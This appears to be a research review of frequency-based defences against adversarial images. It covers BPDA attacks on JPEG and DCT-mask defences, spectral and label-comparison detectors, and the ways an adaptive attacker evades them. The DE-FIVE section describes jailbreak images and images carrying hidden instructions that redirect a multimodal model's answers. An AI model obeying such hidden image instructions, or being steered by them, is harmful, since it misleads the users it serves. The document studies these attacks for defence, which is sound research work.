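Attackers can get around shattered gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the classifier's output, but substitutes a smooth function for the defence when calculating the gradient. For JPEG, the substitute can be the identity function, because a compressed image looks much like the original. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it still leads the attacker towards an image that the classifier gets wrong.

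Zhang and Gao ran this attack on Inception-v4 with 1,000 steps. They don't state a perturbation budget for it.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 1% |
| Feature Distillation, another JPEG variant with redesigned steps | 73% | 2% |
| Total variation minimisation | 74% | 0% |
| Zhang and Gao's five networks | 78% | 60% |

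JPEG kept almost none of the protection it had shown in the gray-box tests. Total variation minimisation fell to zero, although Guo, Rana and colleagues had recommended it because it is random and hard to differentiate.

The 60% in the last row is probably too high, because an attacker could approximate the defence with a separate smooth function for each of the five networks and add up the gradients. Zhang and Gao argue that an attacker would struggle to find one smooth function that approximates all five versions of the defence, but this attack doesn't need one. Until someone tries it, the 60% is best read as an upper limit.

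### Why a known mask still leaves an opening

An attacker can compute gradients through a DCT mask without the differentiable substitute that JPEG's rounding requires. The gradient of the defended classifier is the network's gradient at the masked image, with the deleted frequencies removed. An attacker who follows this gradient changes only the frequencies that the mask keeps.

The two toy classifiers from the first section show the difference. One responded to alternating pixels, and the other compared the right half of the row with the left. The mask deleted the highest-frequency coefficient of the four. The table gives the budget above which a sign attack on the ramp (10, 12, 14, 16) changes the answer.

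| Classifier | No mask | Mask, attacker unaware | Mask, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating pixels | 0.50 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| Right half against left half | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The mask makes the alternating classifier twice as hard to attack, but a test with an attacker unaware of the mask overestimates this factor as almost five. An attacker who knows about the mask uses the perturbation (1, 1, −1, −1) instead of (1, −1, 1, −1), which matches the network less well but is mostly left intact by the mask. Knowing about the mask doesn't help against the other classifier, because the ordinary attack is already coarse.

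A known mask can make a classifier somewhat more robust by removing the frequencies it is most sensitive to. How robust a real network becomes depends on how sensitive it is to the remaining frequencies. The earlier experiment with single frequency bands is discouraging, because a network trained on only the lowest frequencies had almost no accuracy left when the attack used those same frequencies.

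### What randomness and secrecy add

If the defender draws a new mask for every image, the attacker can't know which frequencies it will keep. Attackers usually respond by drawing many masks, calculating the gradient for each and using the average to perturb the image.

If the mask keeps each coefficient with probability p and the network's gradient is constant, the gradient averaged over many masks is p times the original. It points in the same direction, so the attacker loses nothing by not knowing the mask. The perturbation's average effect is also multiplied by p, but the mask removes the same share of the image. In a real network the gradient changes with the mask, and a good average can take many samples. A perturbation that works for most masks may also need to be larger than one for a single known mask. Randomness therefore makes the attack take more computation, and it may add a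 little real robustness.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that hidden gradients often account for most of the apparent robustness of defences built on random noise. Researchers had come to rely on a checklist of five warning signs to rule this out, but Popovic and colleagues argue that a defence can pass the checklist and still hide its gradients.

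An attacker who can see the whole model (white-box) should do at least as well as one who can't (black-box). *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) therefore treats black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail as strong evidence of hidden gradients. If a defence does very well in a white-box test but only moderately in a black-box one, it may have gained some robustness and also hidden some gradients.

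Unlike fresh randomness, a secret key stays the same. An attacker can still average over the possible keys if there are only a few, and if the key leaks, the defence becomes an ordinary known mask. Taran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who discovered the keys could use BPDA, but they assume in their threat model that the attacker does not discover them.

### Perturbations designed to survive JPEG

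An attacker can also plan for compression from the start. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) does this to protect people, adding perturbations to a person's own photographs to stop others from training an image generator on those photographs to imitate that person. The protection has to survive JPEG compression because social media sites compress uploaded pictures.

They first measured how much of each coefficient's size remains after compression. At quality 50, about 95% or more remained for the coefficient that sets the block's average brightness, but only 15% to 20% for those in the highest-frequency corner, where u + v is at least 10. Over the whole high-frequency zone, 56.5% remained, so JPEG is further from a full high-frequency mask than the corner figure alone would suggest. These figures are for coefficients in general, and a perturbation can survive better or worse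 than the coefficient it is added to, as the rounding example shows.

The method runs real JPEG compression in the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity when calculating gradients, the same technique that defeats JPEG as a defence. It begins at quality 95 and gradually lowers the minimum quality to 50. With a budget of 8/255, Fardin and colleagues report that the survival score rose from about 35% to 91.3%. The score is calculated by multiplying the agreement in direction between the perturbation before and after compression by the share of its length that remains, then taking the square root. Before the square root is taken, the product rose from about 0.12 to 0.83.

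The evidence that these perturbations work is much weaker. The test used four face photographs and a proxy measure, the generator's error when it removes noise from an image. MetaCloak-JPEG scored higher than an earlier method, PhotoGuard, at all nine quality settings, by an average of 0.125, but the standard deviations were about as large as that gain. Fardin and colleagues say tests with generated images are still under way.

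They also claim to be the first to make perturbations robust to JPEG by passing gradients through the compression. This seems mistaken, because *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) thanks Richard Shin for a differentiable version of JPEG and cites a 2017 workshop paper, *JPEG-resistant adversarial images*.

### Patches and textures spread over several bands

The attacks described so far change every pixel a little. A patch attack replaces a small area of the image with a strong, visible pattern, and a texture attack covers an object, such as a shirt, with one. An attacker can print either kind of pattern and use it in front of a camera. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that such patterns were unusually strong in several frequency bands at once, so removing only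 the highest frequencies would leave much of them in place.

Their defence uses frequencies to decide where to filter. It splits the image into bands with a wavelet transform, which records where each detail occurs, and blurs only the regions where the detail in any band exceeds a threshold. An adversarially trained detector then handles perturbations too weak to exceed the threshold.

Most of the tests concern finding people in photographs. The detector was an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, and the attackers knew the defence. The measure is average precision, which rises when the detector finds more people and falls when it raises false alarms. A perfect score is 100%.

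| Defence added to the detector | Clean images | Patch attack | Texture attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 55.5% | 29.1% |
| JPEG-based filter (Feature Distillation) | 89.9% | 52.6% | 26.0% |
| Wavelet-based blurring | 96.1% | 88.0% | 70.1% |

The JPEG-based filter made the detector worse in every column. When Zhang, Chang and colleagues replaced the wavelets in their method with a DCT, the score under the patch attack was 55.4%, no better than without the extra defence. They explain that a DCT of the whole image shows which frequencies are strong but not where they are. Using only the finest wavelet level, instead of several, also lowered the score, to 75.7%.

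They tried three attacks written specifically against the defence. One followed the gradient through the blurring, one penalised strong wavelet coefficients, and one limited the pattern's contrast to keep it below the threshold. The contrast limit worked best against an ordinary detector, lowering its score to 58.8%. The wavelet penalty worked best against the adversarially trained detector, though the score was still 88.0%. A test with only one adaptive attack could have missed the most effective attack on either detector.

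The theoretical argument for combining the two defences has a gap. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that a small pixel change can produce only small wavelet detail, but this doesn't support their conclusion that an attacker who keeps the detail small must also keep the pixel changes small. For example, brightening a whole region evenly can change its pixels a great deal while adding detail only at the region's edges. The evidence that the combination works therefore comes from the experiments, and a new kind of attack could still get through.

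A small test also attacked an ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, with patches that covered 10% of the picture, each aimed at one of five target categories. Adding the wavelet defence to adversarial training raised the share of failed attacks from 16–76% to 79–100%. An attack counted as failed if the classifier didn't give the attacker's label, even if its answer was still wrong.

### The cut-off and the cost in clean accuracy

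Lowering a mask's cut-off removes more of an attack but also more of the image. Zhang, Jung and Liang tested a range of mask radii without adversarial training. As the radius shrank, the competition score rose substantially and accuracy on 5,000 clean images fell. However, the attackers in the competition couldn't see the model, and the trade-off is different against an attacker who knows the cut-off.

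By the first-order prediction, the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the answer has length

m(x) / ‖g‖ without a mask, and m(x′) / ‖g_low‖ with one

where x′ is the masked clean image, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and g_low is the part of the gradient in the frequencies that the mask keeps. The mask helps against an aware attacker only if it shortens the gradient by a larger factor than it shrinks the margin. For example, a mask that deletes 36% of the gradient's energy leaves 80% of its length. It helps on images that keep more than 80% of their margin and does harm on the others. A very low cut-off can therefore lower robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy, even though it removes more of every perturbation.

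Whether a defence raises overall accuracy also depends on how often images are attacked. If a share s of the images are attacked, the defence helps overall when its gain on those, times s, exceeds its loss on the clean ones, times 1 − s. In Zhang and Gao's ResNet tests, JPEG lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.9 percentage points. It raised accuracy by 40.5 points against the iterative gray-box attack at 4/255, so it helps overall if more than about 11% of images are attacked. Against Fast Gradient Sign transfer attacks at 2/255, it gained 5.9 points, which puts the break-even share at 45%. In the white-box test on Inception-v4, JPEG lost 4 points on clean images and gained 1 on attacked ones, so the break-even share is 80%.

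### What a test must report

A test counts as evidence about masking only if it states the exact operation, including the block size and the cut-off relative to the network's input. It must also report the attack, the number of steps, the norm, the perturbation budget, and accuracy on clean images with the filter in place. Dziugaite and colleagues did not report clean accuracy with the filter, and Zhang and Gao did not report the budget for their white-box test.

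To separate the effect of the mask from that of retraining, an experimenter has to test four systems: an ordinary network and a retrained one, each with and without the mask. Each system needs its own newly computed attack. If the experimenter tests all four on perturbations made for the ordinary network, the retrained ones gain an advantage unrelated to frequencies. Another control, such as flipping the signs of the same coefficients and retraining, would show whether deleting them matters.

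The attack should target the complete defence, using a substitute gradient for any rounding and averaging gradients over any random choices. For a mask, the tests should include an attack confined to the retained frequencies, since the mask does not remove any of that perturbation. The experimenter should also raise the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole image, so an attack that still fails is broken, and its failures at smaller budgets are not evidence of robustness.

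## Tests of masking as a detector of adversarial images

Masking can help detect an attack even when it fails as a defence. The simplest detector classifies an image before and after masking and flags it if the labels differ. The operator can then reject the image or have a person check it.

The detector misses a successful attack only if masking leaves the attacker's label in place, so it can work even when masking doesn't restore the correct label. If an attack makes a classifier label a dog as a toaster and the masked copy is labeled a wolf, the detector still catches the attack. Restoring the correct label also replaces the attacker's label, so the detection rate for successful attacks is at least the share of them that the same mask repairs.

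The same reasoning gives a minimum false alarm rate. If a mask lowers clean accuracy by 5 percentage points, it has changed the labels of at least 5% of ordinary images, and each change triggers an alarm. JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of Zhang and Gao's ResNet on clean images by 4.9 points, so a detector that used JPEG compression would flag at least 4.9% of those images.

### A DCT filter that compares labels

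In *Feature-Filter*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built this detector with a DCT mask. They divide image content into "dominant" features, which people understand, and "recessive" features, which people miss but networks use. They argue that an attacker must alter the recessive features to stay unnoticed, and that deleting high frequencies removes most of these features.

The filter applies a square mask to the DCT of the whole image, keeping the lowest share α of the frequencies along each axis. The detector's only setting is α. It compares only the top labels, so it needs no training or access to the model's probabilities.

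Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 500 CIFAR-10 images and 50 ImageNet images attacked with the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, excluding failed attacks. Inception V3, a convolutional network, classified the ImageNet images. In the table, false alarms are the share of ordinary images that the detector flagged.

| α | Coefficients kept | CIFAR-10 attacks detected | CIFAR-10 false alarms | ImageNet attacks detected | ImageNet false alarms |
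|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 97.0% | 1.2% | 72% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 98.2% | 3.0% | 84% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 98.2% | 5.8% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 98.2% | 10.8% | 100% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 95.6% | 20.8% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 96.2% | 34.0% | 100% | 10% |

The best cut-off depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, deleting the highest-frequency tenth of the coefficients detects nearly every attack, and a lower cut-off only adds false alarms. On ImageNet, the mask has to remove about a third of the coefficients to work as well. This fits the earlier finding that perturbations on larger photographs lie at lower frequencies, though the two tests also used different networks.

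The ImageNet figures are rough. They vary in steps of two percentage points, which suggests that the test used about 50 ordinary images as well as 50 attacked ones. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images overall would flag none in a sample of 50 about 8% of the time.

The choice of attack probably helped too, because Carlini-Wagner attacks are easy to disrupt. In the same study, rotating CIFAR-10 images by 10 degrees detected 93.3% of the attacks, with 14.5% false alarms. Rotation isn't designed to remove a frequency band, so much of the detection must come from how fragile these attacks are. The DCT filter still did better, with an area under the curve of 96.2%, against 92.0% for rotation. This measure combines detection and false alarms over many settings. Non-local means, a smoothing method that averages similar patches, came close to the filter with 95.8%.

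Liu and colleagues also ran a user study to check that the filter removes only information people don't need to recognise objects. Fifty participants labelled 300 filtered versions of 30 ordinary ImageNet photographs. They could name up to five objects per picture, and an answer counted as correct if any of these matched the official label. Participants were right 98.7% of the time at α = 0.9 and 96.5% at α = 0.6.

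The test was easy because each photograph appeared in ten versions on average, and a participant could have recognised a blurrier version from a sharper one seen earlier. It's still plausible that people can recognise images without the finest patterns. The weak step in the argument is the claim that an attack people can't see must lie in those patterns, since low-frequency perturbations can also be invisible when the budget is small.

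### Measuring how far the probabilities move

Feature squeezing (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), an earlier detector, uses the model's probabilities as well as its top label. It simplifies, or "squeezes", an image, then adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities that the model gives each label before and after. This score runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when all the probability moves to other labels. The detector flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

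The two rules can give different results. If masking changes the probabilities of two labels from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top label changes but the score is only 0.04. If it changes them from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the top label stays the same but the score is 0.78. A threshold on the score can therefore avoid flagging images whose top two labels were nearly tied, and it can detect an attack that masking weakens without changing the top label.

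Xu and colleagues used squeezers instead of a DCT mask. One squeezer rounds pixel values to fewer levels, which isn't a low-pass filter. The others smooth the image with either non-local means or a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Xu and colleagues combined several squeezers by taking the highest score. They set the threshold using only ordinary images, so that no more than 5% of those images scored above it.

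On new images from eleven attacks, the best combinations detected 98.2% of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, with false-alarm rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%, respectively. Detecting attacks was easier than restoring the correct labels. For one Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, a median filter restored the correct label on 84% of the images, while the detector based on that filter caught every successful attack in the test.

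On CIFAR-10, the combined detector caught between 98% and 100% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks, but only 55% of iterative sign attacks and 21% of single-step ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the older attacks are harder to catch because they make larger changes. Size can't be the whole reason, because their iterative attack changed CIFAR-10 pixels by at most about 2/255, less than one of the Carlini-Wagner attacks that the detector nearly always caught. Since detection can vary this much between attacks, Feature-Filter's 98% is hard to generalise, because Liu and colleagues tested only a Carlini-Wagner attack.

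### Detectors that read the spectrum

Another approach looks for the perturbation in the image itself, without comparing two answers. *Automated Detection System for Adversarial Examples with High-Frequency Noises Sieve* (2019) assumes that most perturbations are high-frequency and reports accurate detection on MNIST and ImageNet. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features* (2023) increases local contrast, applies a high-pass filter and trains a classifier on the result. The filter leaves the outlines of objects in ordinary images and scattered dots in attacked ones. Both detectors depend on the attacker using high-frequency patterns, which many attacks don't need.

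*Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* describes a defence for image-enlarging models that applies random DCT masks only when a detector classifies the image as adversarial. The detector is a small network that receives the image's DCT, averaged over the colour channels and over small blocks of coefficients. The masks are applied to both the image and the enlarging network's internal feature maps. Skipping them for other images preserves fine detail.

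Each mask keeps every coefficient below a cut-off drawn at random between 43% and 50% of the largest radius in the spectrum. Above the cut-off, it keeps or removes each coefficient at random. According to the paper's explanation, finer patterns should be more likely to be removed. The printed formula is probably a mistake, because it keeps each coefficient with a probability equal to its relative radius, which makes finer patterns more likely to be kept.

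The results are in peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels how close the enlarged picture is to the true one. Higher is better.

| System | Clean images | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.33 | 18.98 |
| Adversarial training | 29.27 | 22.13 |
| Adversarial training, masks always on | 28.45 | 26.73 |
| Adversarial training, masks switched by the detector | 29.30 | 26.88 |

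Leaving the masks on lowers quality on clean images by 0.88 decibels, which is about 22% more squared error. The switch avoids nearly all of this loss without lowering quality under attack. The paper gives no detection rate, but the detector must have been right most of the time to produce these figures.

The switch also gives attackers a new target. The researchers did not attack the detector during adversarial training, and its yes-or-no decision provides no useful gradient for an ordinary gradient attack. An attacker who does fool the detector turns off every mask at once. The row for adversarial training alone shows roughly how much protection would remain.

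### DE-FIVE and malicious images for multimodal models

*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies spectral detection to two kinds of images that attack multimodal models. A jailbreak image makes a model comply with requests that it should refuse. A meta-instruction image carries a hidden instruction that changes how the model answers the user's question, for example by making it answer in another language or with a political slant.

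Half of the detector computes a Fourier score, which is the average of two numbers from the image's Fourier spectrum. The first is the energy outside a circle of low frequencies divided by the energy inside it. The circle's radius is only 8, so "high-frequency" here covers nearly everything except the coarsest patterns. The second is the sum of q log q, where q is each frequency's share of the spectrum's total magnitude. This is entropy with its sign reversed, so it falls as the spectrum becomes more evenly spread, although the paper describes it as rising.

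The other half of DE-FIVE uses embeddings, the numbers with which the model's visual encoder represents an image. It makes 50 copies of the image, hides a random 99% of each, and records how the copies' embeddings differ from the original's. These masks hide parts of the picture rather than frequencies. It then compares this difference with the average difference for 32 known malicious images. DE-FIVE adds the scores from the two halves, with a weight of only 0.1 or 0.2 on the Fourier score.

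The meta-instruction test used 25 ordinary ImageNet images and 300 malicious ones, and the jailbreak test used 200 of each. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing gives 50%. The table shows results on LLaVA-1.6, an open multimodal model. VLMGuard, the strongest of the five rival detectors, trains a classifier on unlabelled data.

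| Detector | Meta-instructions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Energy ratio alone | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Entropy alone | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Both Fourier numbers | 86.5% | 87.3% |
| Embeddings alone, 32 malicious examples | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| Embeddings alone, 64 malicious examples | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| DE-FIVE, 32 malicious examples | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| VLMGuard | 92.9% | 94.3% |

The other four competing methods, Perplexity, GradSafe, MirrorCheck and JailGuard, scored 65% to 80% on meta-instructions and 69% to 91% on jailbreaks. On a second model, Phi-3-Vision, DE-FIVE again had the highest average score, though its lead over VLMGuard on jailbreaks was only 0.3 points.

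The embeddings therefore contribute more to detection than the spectrum does. Adding the Fourier score improves the embedding detector by 2 to 3 points, about as much as doubling the number of malicious examples. It is also unclear whether attacks should raise or lower the Fourier score. Zhong and colleagues justify the Fourier features with earlier work in which attacks weakened high frequencies. In their formula, though, extra fine detail raises one part of the score, the energy ratio, but lowers the other, the entropy number, if it spreads the spectrum more evenly.

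The meta-instruction test includes only 25 ordinary images, so one wrongly flagged image changes the false-alarm rate by four percentage points. The test pairs each image with 20 questions, but neither half of the detector uses the question, so the repeats add no independent evidence about false alarms. Zhong and colleagues also chose the Fourier weight that gave the best results for each attack, though a single weight of 0.1 would still have beaten VLMGuard on both.

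None of the reported tests took the 32 malicious examples from a different kind of attack than the test images, and none included an attacker who knew the detector. The Fourier half uses no malicious examples, so its 87% may be a better estimate of performance against an unfamiliar attack.

### How many alarms are real

A detector that performs well on a balanced test set can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector flags 95% of adversarial images and 5% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 images, it flags 95 of the 100 adversarial images and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only about 1.9% of the 5,090 flagged images are adversarial.

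In general, if a share s of images are adversarial, the detection rate is t and the false-alarm rate is f, then

share of alarms that are real = st / (st + (1 − s)f)

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be real. An experimenter would need to run a detector on roughly 3,000 ordinary images without a single alarm to show with 95% confidence that it had reached this rate.

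Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.9% to 1.3%, detection of successful attacks fell from 84.5% to 61.9%. If 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from about 1.7% to only 4.6%.

How much a 5% false-alarm rate matters depends on what an alarm triggers. In the image-enlarging system, a false alarm only makes one picture slightly softer. If an alarm blocks a user or sends a case to a human reviewer, that rate is probably too high.

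Several alarms from the same user can also be more informative than one. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker often needs many attempts, and their detector flagged 20% to 25% of the failed ones. If alarms were independent, someone who sent 100 failed attempts would trigger 20 or more alarms, while an ordinary user who sent 100 images would trigger about 5. The estimate for failed attempts is uncertain because the whole CIFAR-10 set contained only 27 of them.

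### Ordinary images that behave like attacks

Some ordinary images, like the clean ramp with a small margin in the four-pixel example, cause false alarms because their labels depend on fine detail. False alarms will therefore probably be most common among images that are already hard for the model to classify, such as photos of dog breeds that differ mainly in coat texture.

Noise has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian, Poisson or salt-and-pepper noise to ImageNet photographs and kept those that the network still labelled as before. At α = 0.8, the detector flagged 21% to 25% of these harmless images, although it had flagged none of the clean ones. They emphasise a top-5 measure, which lowers the rate to between 7% and 10%, presumably because it accepts any of the five most likely labels, but their proposed detector compares only the top label. For a camera that works in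 poor light, noisy images are a more realistic test than clean ones.

Blur and compression cause the opposite problem. Blurring or shrinking a picture after an attack leaves little in the band that the mask deletes. The masked copy is then almost identical to the picture the model received, so the model gives both the same label whether or not the attack survived. Compression can also cause errors in a detector that uses the spectrum, because it removes real texture and adds block edges. Liu and colleagues tested noise but not blur or compression, and Zhong and colleagues tested none of the three.

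### Attacks that keep both answers the same

An attacker who knows about the detector tries to make the original and the masked copy produce the same wrong label. Some attacks do this without extra effort. For example, the earlier toy classifier, which compares the two halves of a row, still gave the wrong label after masking, so a detector would have missed that attack.

An attacker can evade Feature-Filter by masking a perturbed image before submitting it, because applying a mask of zeros and ones a second time has no further effect. The detector's masked copy is then identical to the submitted image, apart from rounding of the pixel values, so the labels will almost always match. The attacker only needs a perturbation that works at the remaining frequencies, and Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attack worked on every image they tried. Choosing α at random wouldn't help if the attacker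 used a cut-off below the lowest the detector might choose.

The submitted picture would be slightly soft, but people would still recognise it, according to Liu and colleagues' user study. If the attacker must keep the change to every pixel within a fixed limit, softening sharp edges may exceed it. The attacker can then leave the image's fine detail alone and restrict only the perturbation to low frequencies. The detector will catch this attack only if the wrong label depends on the image's real fine detail, which happens with some low-frequency attacks.

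More generally, the attacker can include the detector in the calculation. For a DCT mask, this means searching for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c [ℓ(x′) + ℓ(IDCT(M ⊙ DCT(x′)))]

where ℓ is small when the model gives the attacker's label, and c sets how much success matters compared with staying close to the original. The attacker needs none of the substitute gradients that Athalye and colleagues used against rounding. Liu and colleagues did not run such a test.

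In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten other detectors, including one based on blurring, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered attackers who didn't know a detector was present, attackers who knew how it had been trained but had no access to it, and attackers who knew everything about it. Attackers with full knowledge evaded all ten detectors, and several detectors were much weaker than claimed even against attackers who didn't know about them. Carlini and Wagner warn that an obvious but poor choice of loss function can make a weak detector look strong.

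He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing in the same way and found undetected adversarial versions of every image they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had a lower average score than the originals, so no threshold would have separated the two groups reliably. Evading the detector required perturbations about three times as large as those needed to fool an undefended model, but on CIFAR-10 they still typically changed pixel values by less than 3 on the 255-point scale.

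Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on MNIST with a different model and a much stricter threshold, and the untargeted version succeeded on 68% of images. When they limited each pixel's change to 0.3 of the full range, its success rate fell to 1%. But they applied this limit by clipping the changes after the attack had finished, and an attack designed to stay within the limit would probably do better. MNIST is also easier to defend, because its digits are almost black and white and lose little when squeezed.

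Varying one squeezer's setting at random reduced the success rate of an attack with no limit on pixel changes from 68% to 17%. An attacker who planned for three possible settings at once raised it to 47%, although many of the resulting digits were visibly distorted.

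## Experiments that remove high frequencies from ordinary images shown to multimodal models

Masking high frequencies can change a multimodal model's answer about an ordinary image, which causes a false alarm in a detector that relies on such changes. How often this happens depends on the question as well as the image. After a filter removes the fine detail from a street photograph, a model may still answer "Is there a bus?" correctly but fail on "What is the number on the bus?"

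Several research groups have looked for differences of this kind in images without adversarial perturbations. They used Fourier filters, noise, black boxes or filters inside the model rather than applying a hard DCT mask to the image, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effects of such a mask.

### From pixels to text

A multimodal model resizes or tiles the picture and passes it to an image encoder, usually a vision transformer, which turns each square patch into a list of numbers called a visual token. The encoder uses attention to update each token with a weighted mixture of the others. A small network called the connector converts the visual tokens into the format the language model uses for pieces of text. In the most common design, the language model processes visual and text tokens together, layer by layer, and writes the answer one token at a time.

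An experimenter can filter an image's pixels before they enter the encoder or filter the tokens that the encoder outputs. The tokens form a grid, so each component of the token vectors can be Fourier transformed across it, but "high frequency" means something different on this grid. LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 by 24 tokens. The finest pattern the tokens can form repeats every two patches, or 28 pixels, so at most 12 cycles fit across the image, compared with 168 for the pixels.

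A token filter removes sharp differences between neighbouring patches but may preserve the detail inside each patch. Suppose one number in each token measures how much fine texture its patch contains. A striped shirt that covers six patches gives the row (5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5). A token filter leaves this row unchanged, although a pixel filter could erase the stripes. If small print covers every other patch, the row is (5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0), and deleting the highest frequency turns it into 2.5 everywhere, so this number no longer distinguishes patches with print from patches without it.

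### Filtering the visual tokens

In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of connecting an encoder to a language model. They trained all three on the same data, using the SigLIP2-So400m encoder and Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

In the "in-context" design, the visual tokens join the text tokens at the start and pass through every layer. The other two designs supply visual features to each layer separately. One feeds them into the layer's existing attention, and the other adds new attention blocks with learned gates that control their strength. The in-context design scored best overall, with its largest leads on video and on reading text in images.

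To test whether fine patterns explained the lead on text, the researchers applied a radial Fourier mask to the visual tokens inside the language model. They divided its layers into four groups, from early to late, and filtered one group at a time. The in-context models lost the most accuracy at every size. Their losses were largest on text and charts, particularly when the two middle groups were filtered. Accuracy fell less on visual perception questions and hardly changed on general-knowledge questions. The paper shows the effect sizes only as bar charts.

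The mask deletes coefficients with frequencies above 0.9 k_max, where k_max is the highest frequency the grid can represent. This removes about 36% of the coefficients if k_max is the limit along one axis, but only about 2% if it is the limit in the corner of the spectrum. Suharitdamrong and colleagues describe the mask as removing only the highest band, which fits the second reading better, but their definition allows both.

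The damage in the middle layers is consistent with another of their measurements. In the in-context model, the high-frequency content of the visual tokens grew through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the last layers. It was also higher for scanned documents and charts than for general photographs.

The two layer-wise designs lost much less accuracy, and the gated one lost almost none. Suharitdamrong and colleagues take this as causal evidence that high-frequency content gives the in-context design its advantage on text. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because filtered tokens in the in-context design continue into all later layers. In the other designs, each layer receives its own copy of the encoder's output, so filtering one group leaves the others with intact copies.

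Comparing tasks within the in-context design avoids that problem, but the general-knowledge questions may depend less on the image, in which case any damage to the tokens would affect them less. A useful control would remove the same amount of energy from a different band, or add random noise of the same size. If scores on text and chart tasks still fell most, the loss of high frequencies in particular would not explain the difference. Suharitdamrong and colleagues report no such control.

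### Giving the encoder extra frequency information

Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HAFI-VLM*, added frequency information instead of removing it. They first measured the share of token energy in low, middle and high frequencies at each layer of three image encoders: CLIP (which learned to match pictures with captions), DINOv2, and a vision transformer trained on labelled images.

Each encoder's energy shares changed from layer to layer in almost the same way on all six image collections, even though the collections had very different spectra. The differences between the three encoders were much larger. Retraining an entire encoder on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, barely changed its pattern. Cui and colleagues call this "spectral response rigidity" and argue that it deprives the language model of detail it needs to answer some questions.

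Part of their argument needs no measurement, because a standard encoder receives the picture but not the question and so produces the same tokens for "Is it indoors?" as for "What does the label say?" But stable energy shares don't show that fine detail is missing, since a weak signal can still be useful if the language model has learned to use it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model whose standard encoder also doesn't receive the question, scores 95.1 out of 100 on DocVQA, a test of reading scanned documents.

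HAFI-VLM gives the encoder frequency information in addition to the complete, unfiltered picture. It applies an 8 by 8 block DCT to the picture and divides the 64 coefficients of each block into 16 low-frequency, 24 middle-frequency and 24 high-frequency ones. It turns each band into its own set of tokens, which the encoder uses at three depths, with weights that depend on the question.

The table compares the original models, versions that Cui and colleagues fine-tuned under the same settings, and the versions with frequency tokens. ChartQA contains questions about charts. POPE tests for object hallucination, which means reporting objects that aren't there, with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph.

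| Model | TextVQA | DocVQA | ChartQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.2 | 21.5 | 18.1 | 86.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned | 64.3 | 24.9 | 18.9 | 86.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with frequency tokens | 68.5 | 31.4 | 24.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.9 | 95.1 | 79.8 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 95.1 | 80.2 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with frequency tokens | 86.2 | 96.1 | 83.9 | 87.9 |

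Compared with the fine-tuned versions, which are the fairer baseline, the frequency tokens added 2.4 to 6.5 points for LLaVA and 1.0 to 3.7 points for Qwen. LLaVA's largest gains were on documents and charts. The language model also had to adapt to the new tokens. Without an adapter that retrains a small part of the language model's first four layers, the LLaVA version with frequency tokens scored 58.9 on TextVQA, less than the fine-tuned model without the tokens.

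When Cui and colleagues tested the bands separately, the low band alone generally reduced accuracy. The middle and high bands were more useful, but neither did as well as all three together. The low band probably adds little because the encoder already captures coarse content well. They show this comparison only in a chart. They say their ablations either masked bands at test time or retrained the model, but not which method they used here. Masking at test time would favour the full combination, because the model had trained with all three bands.

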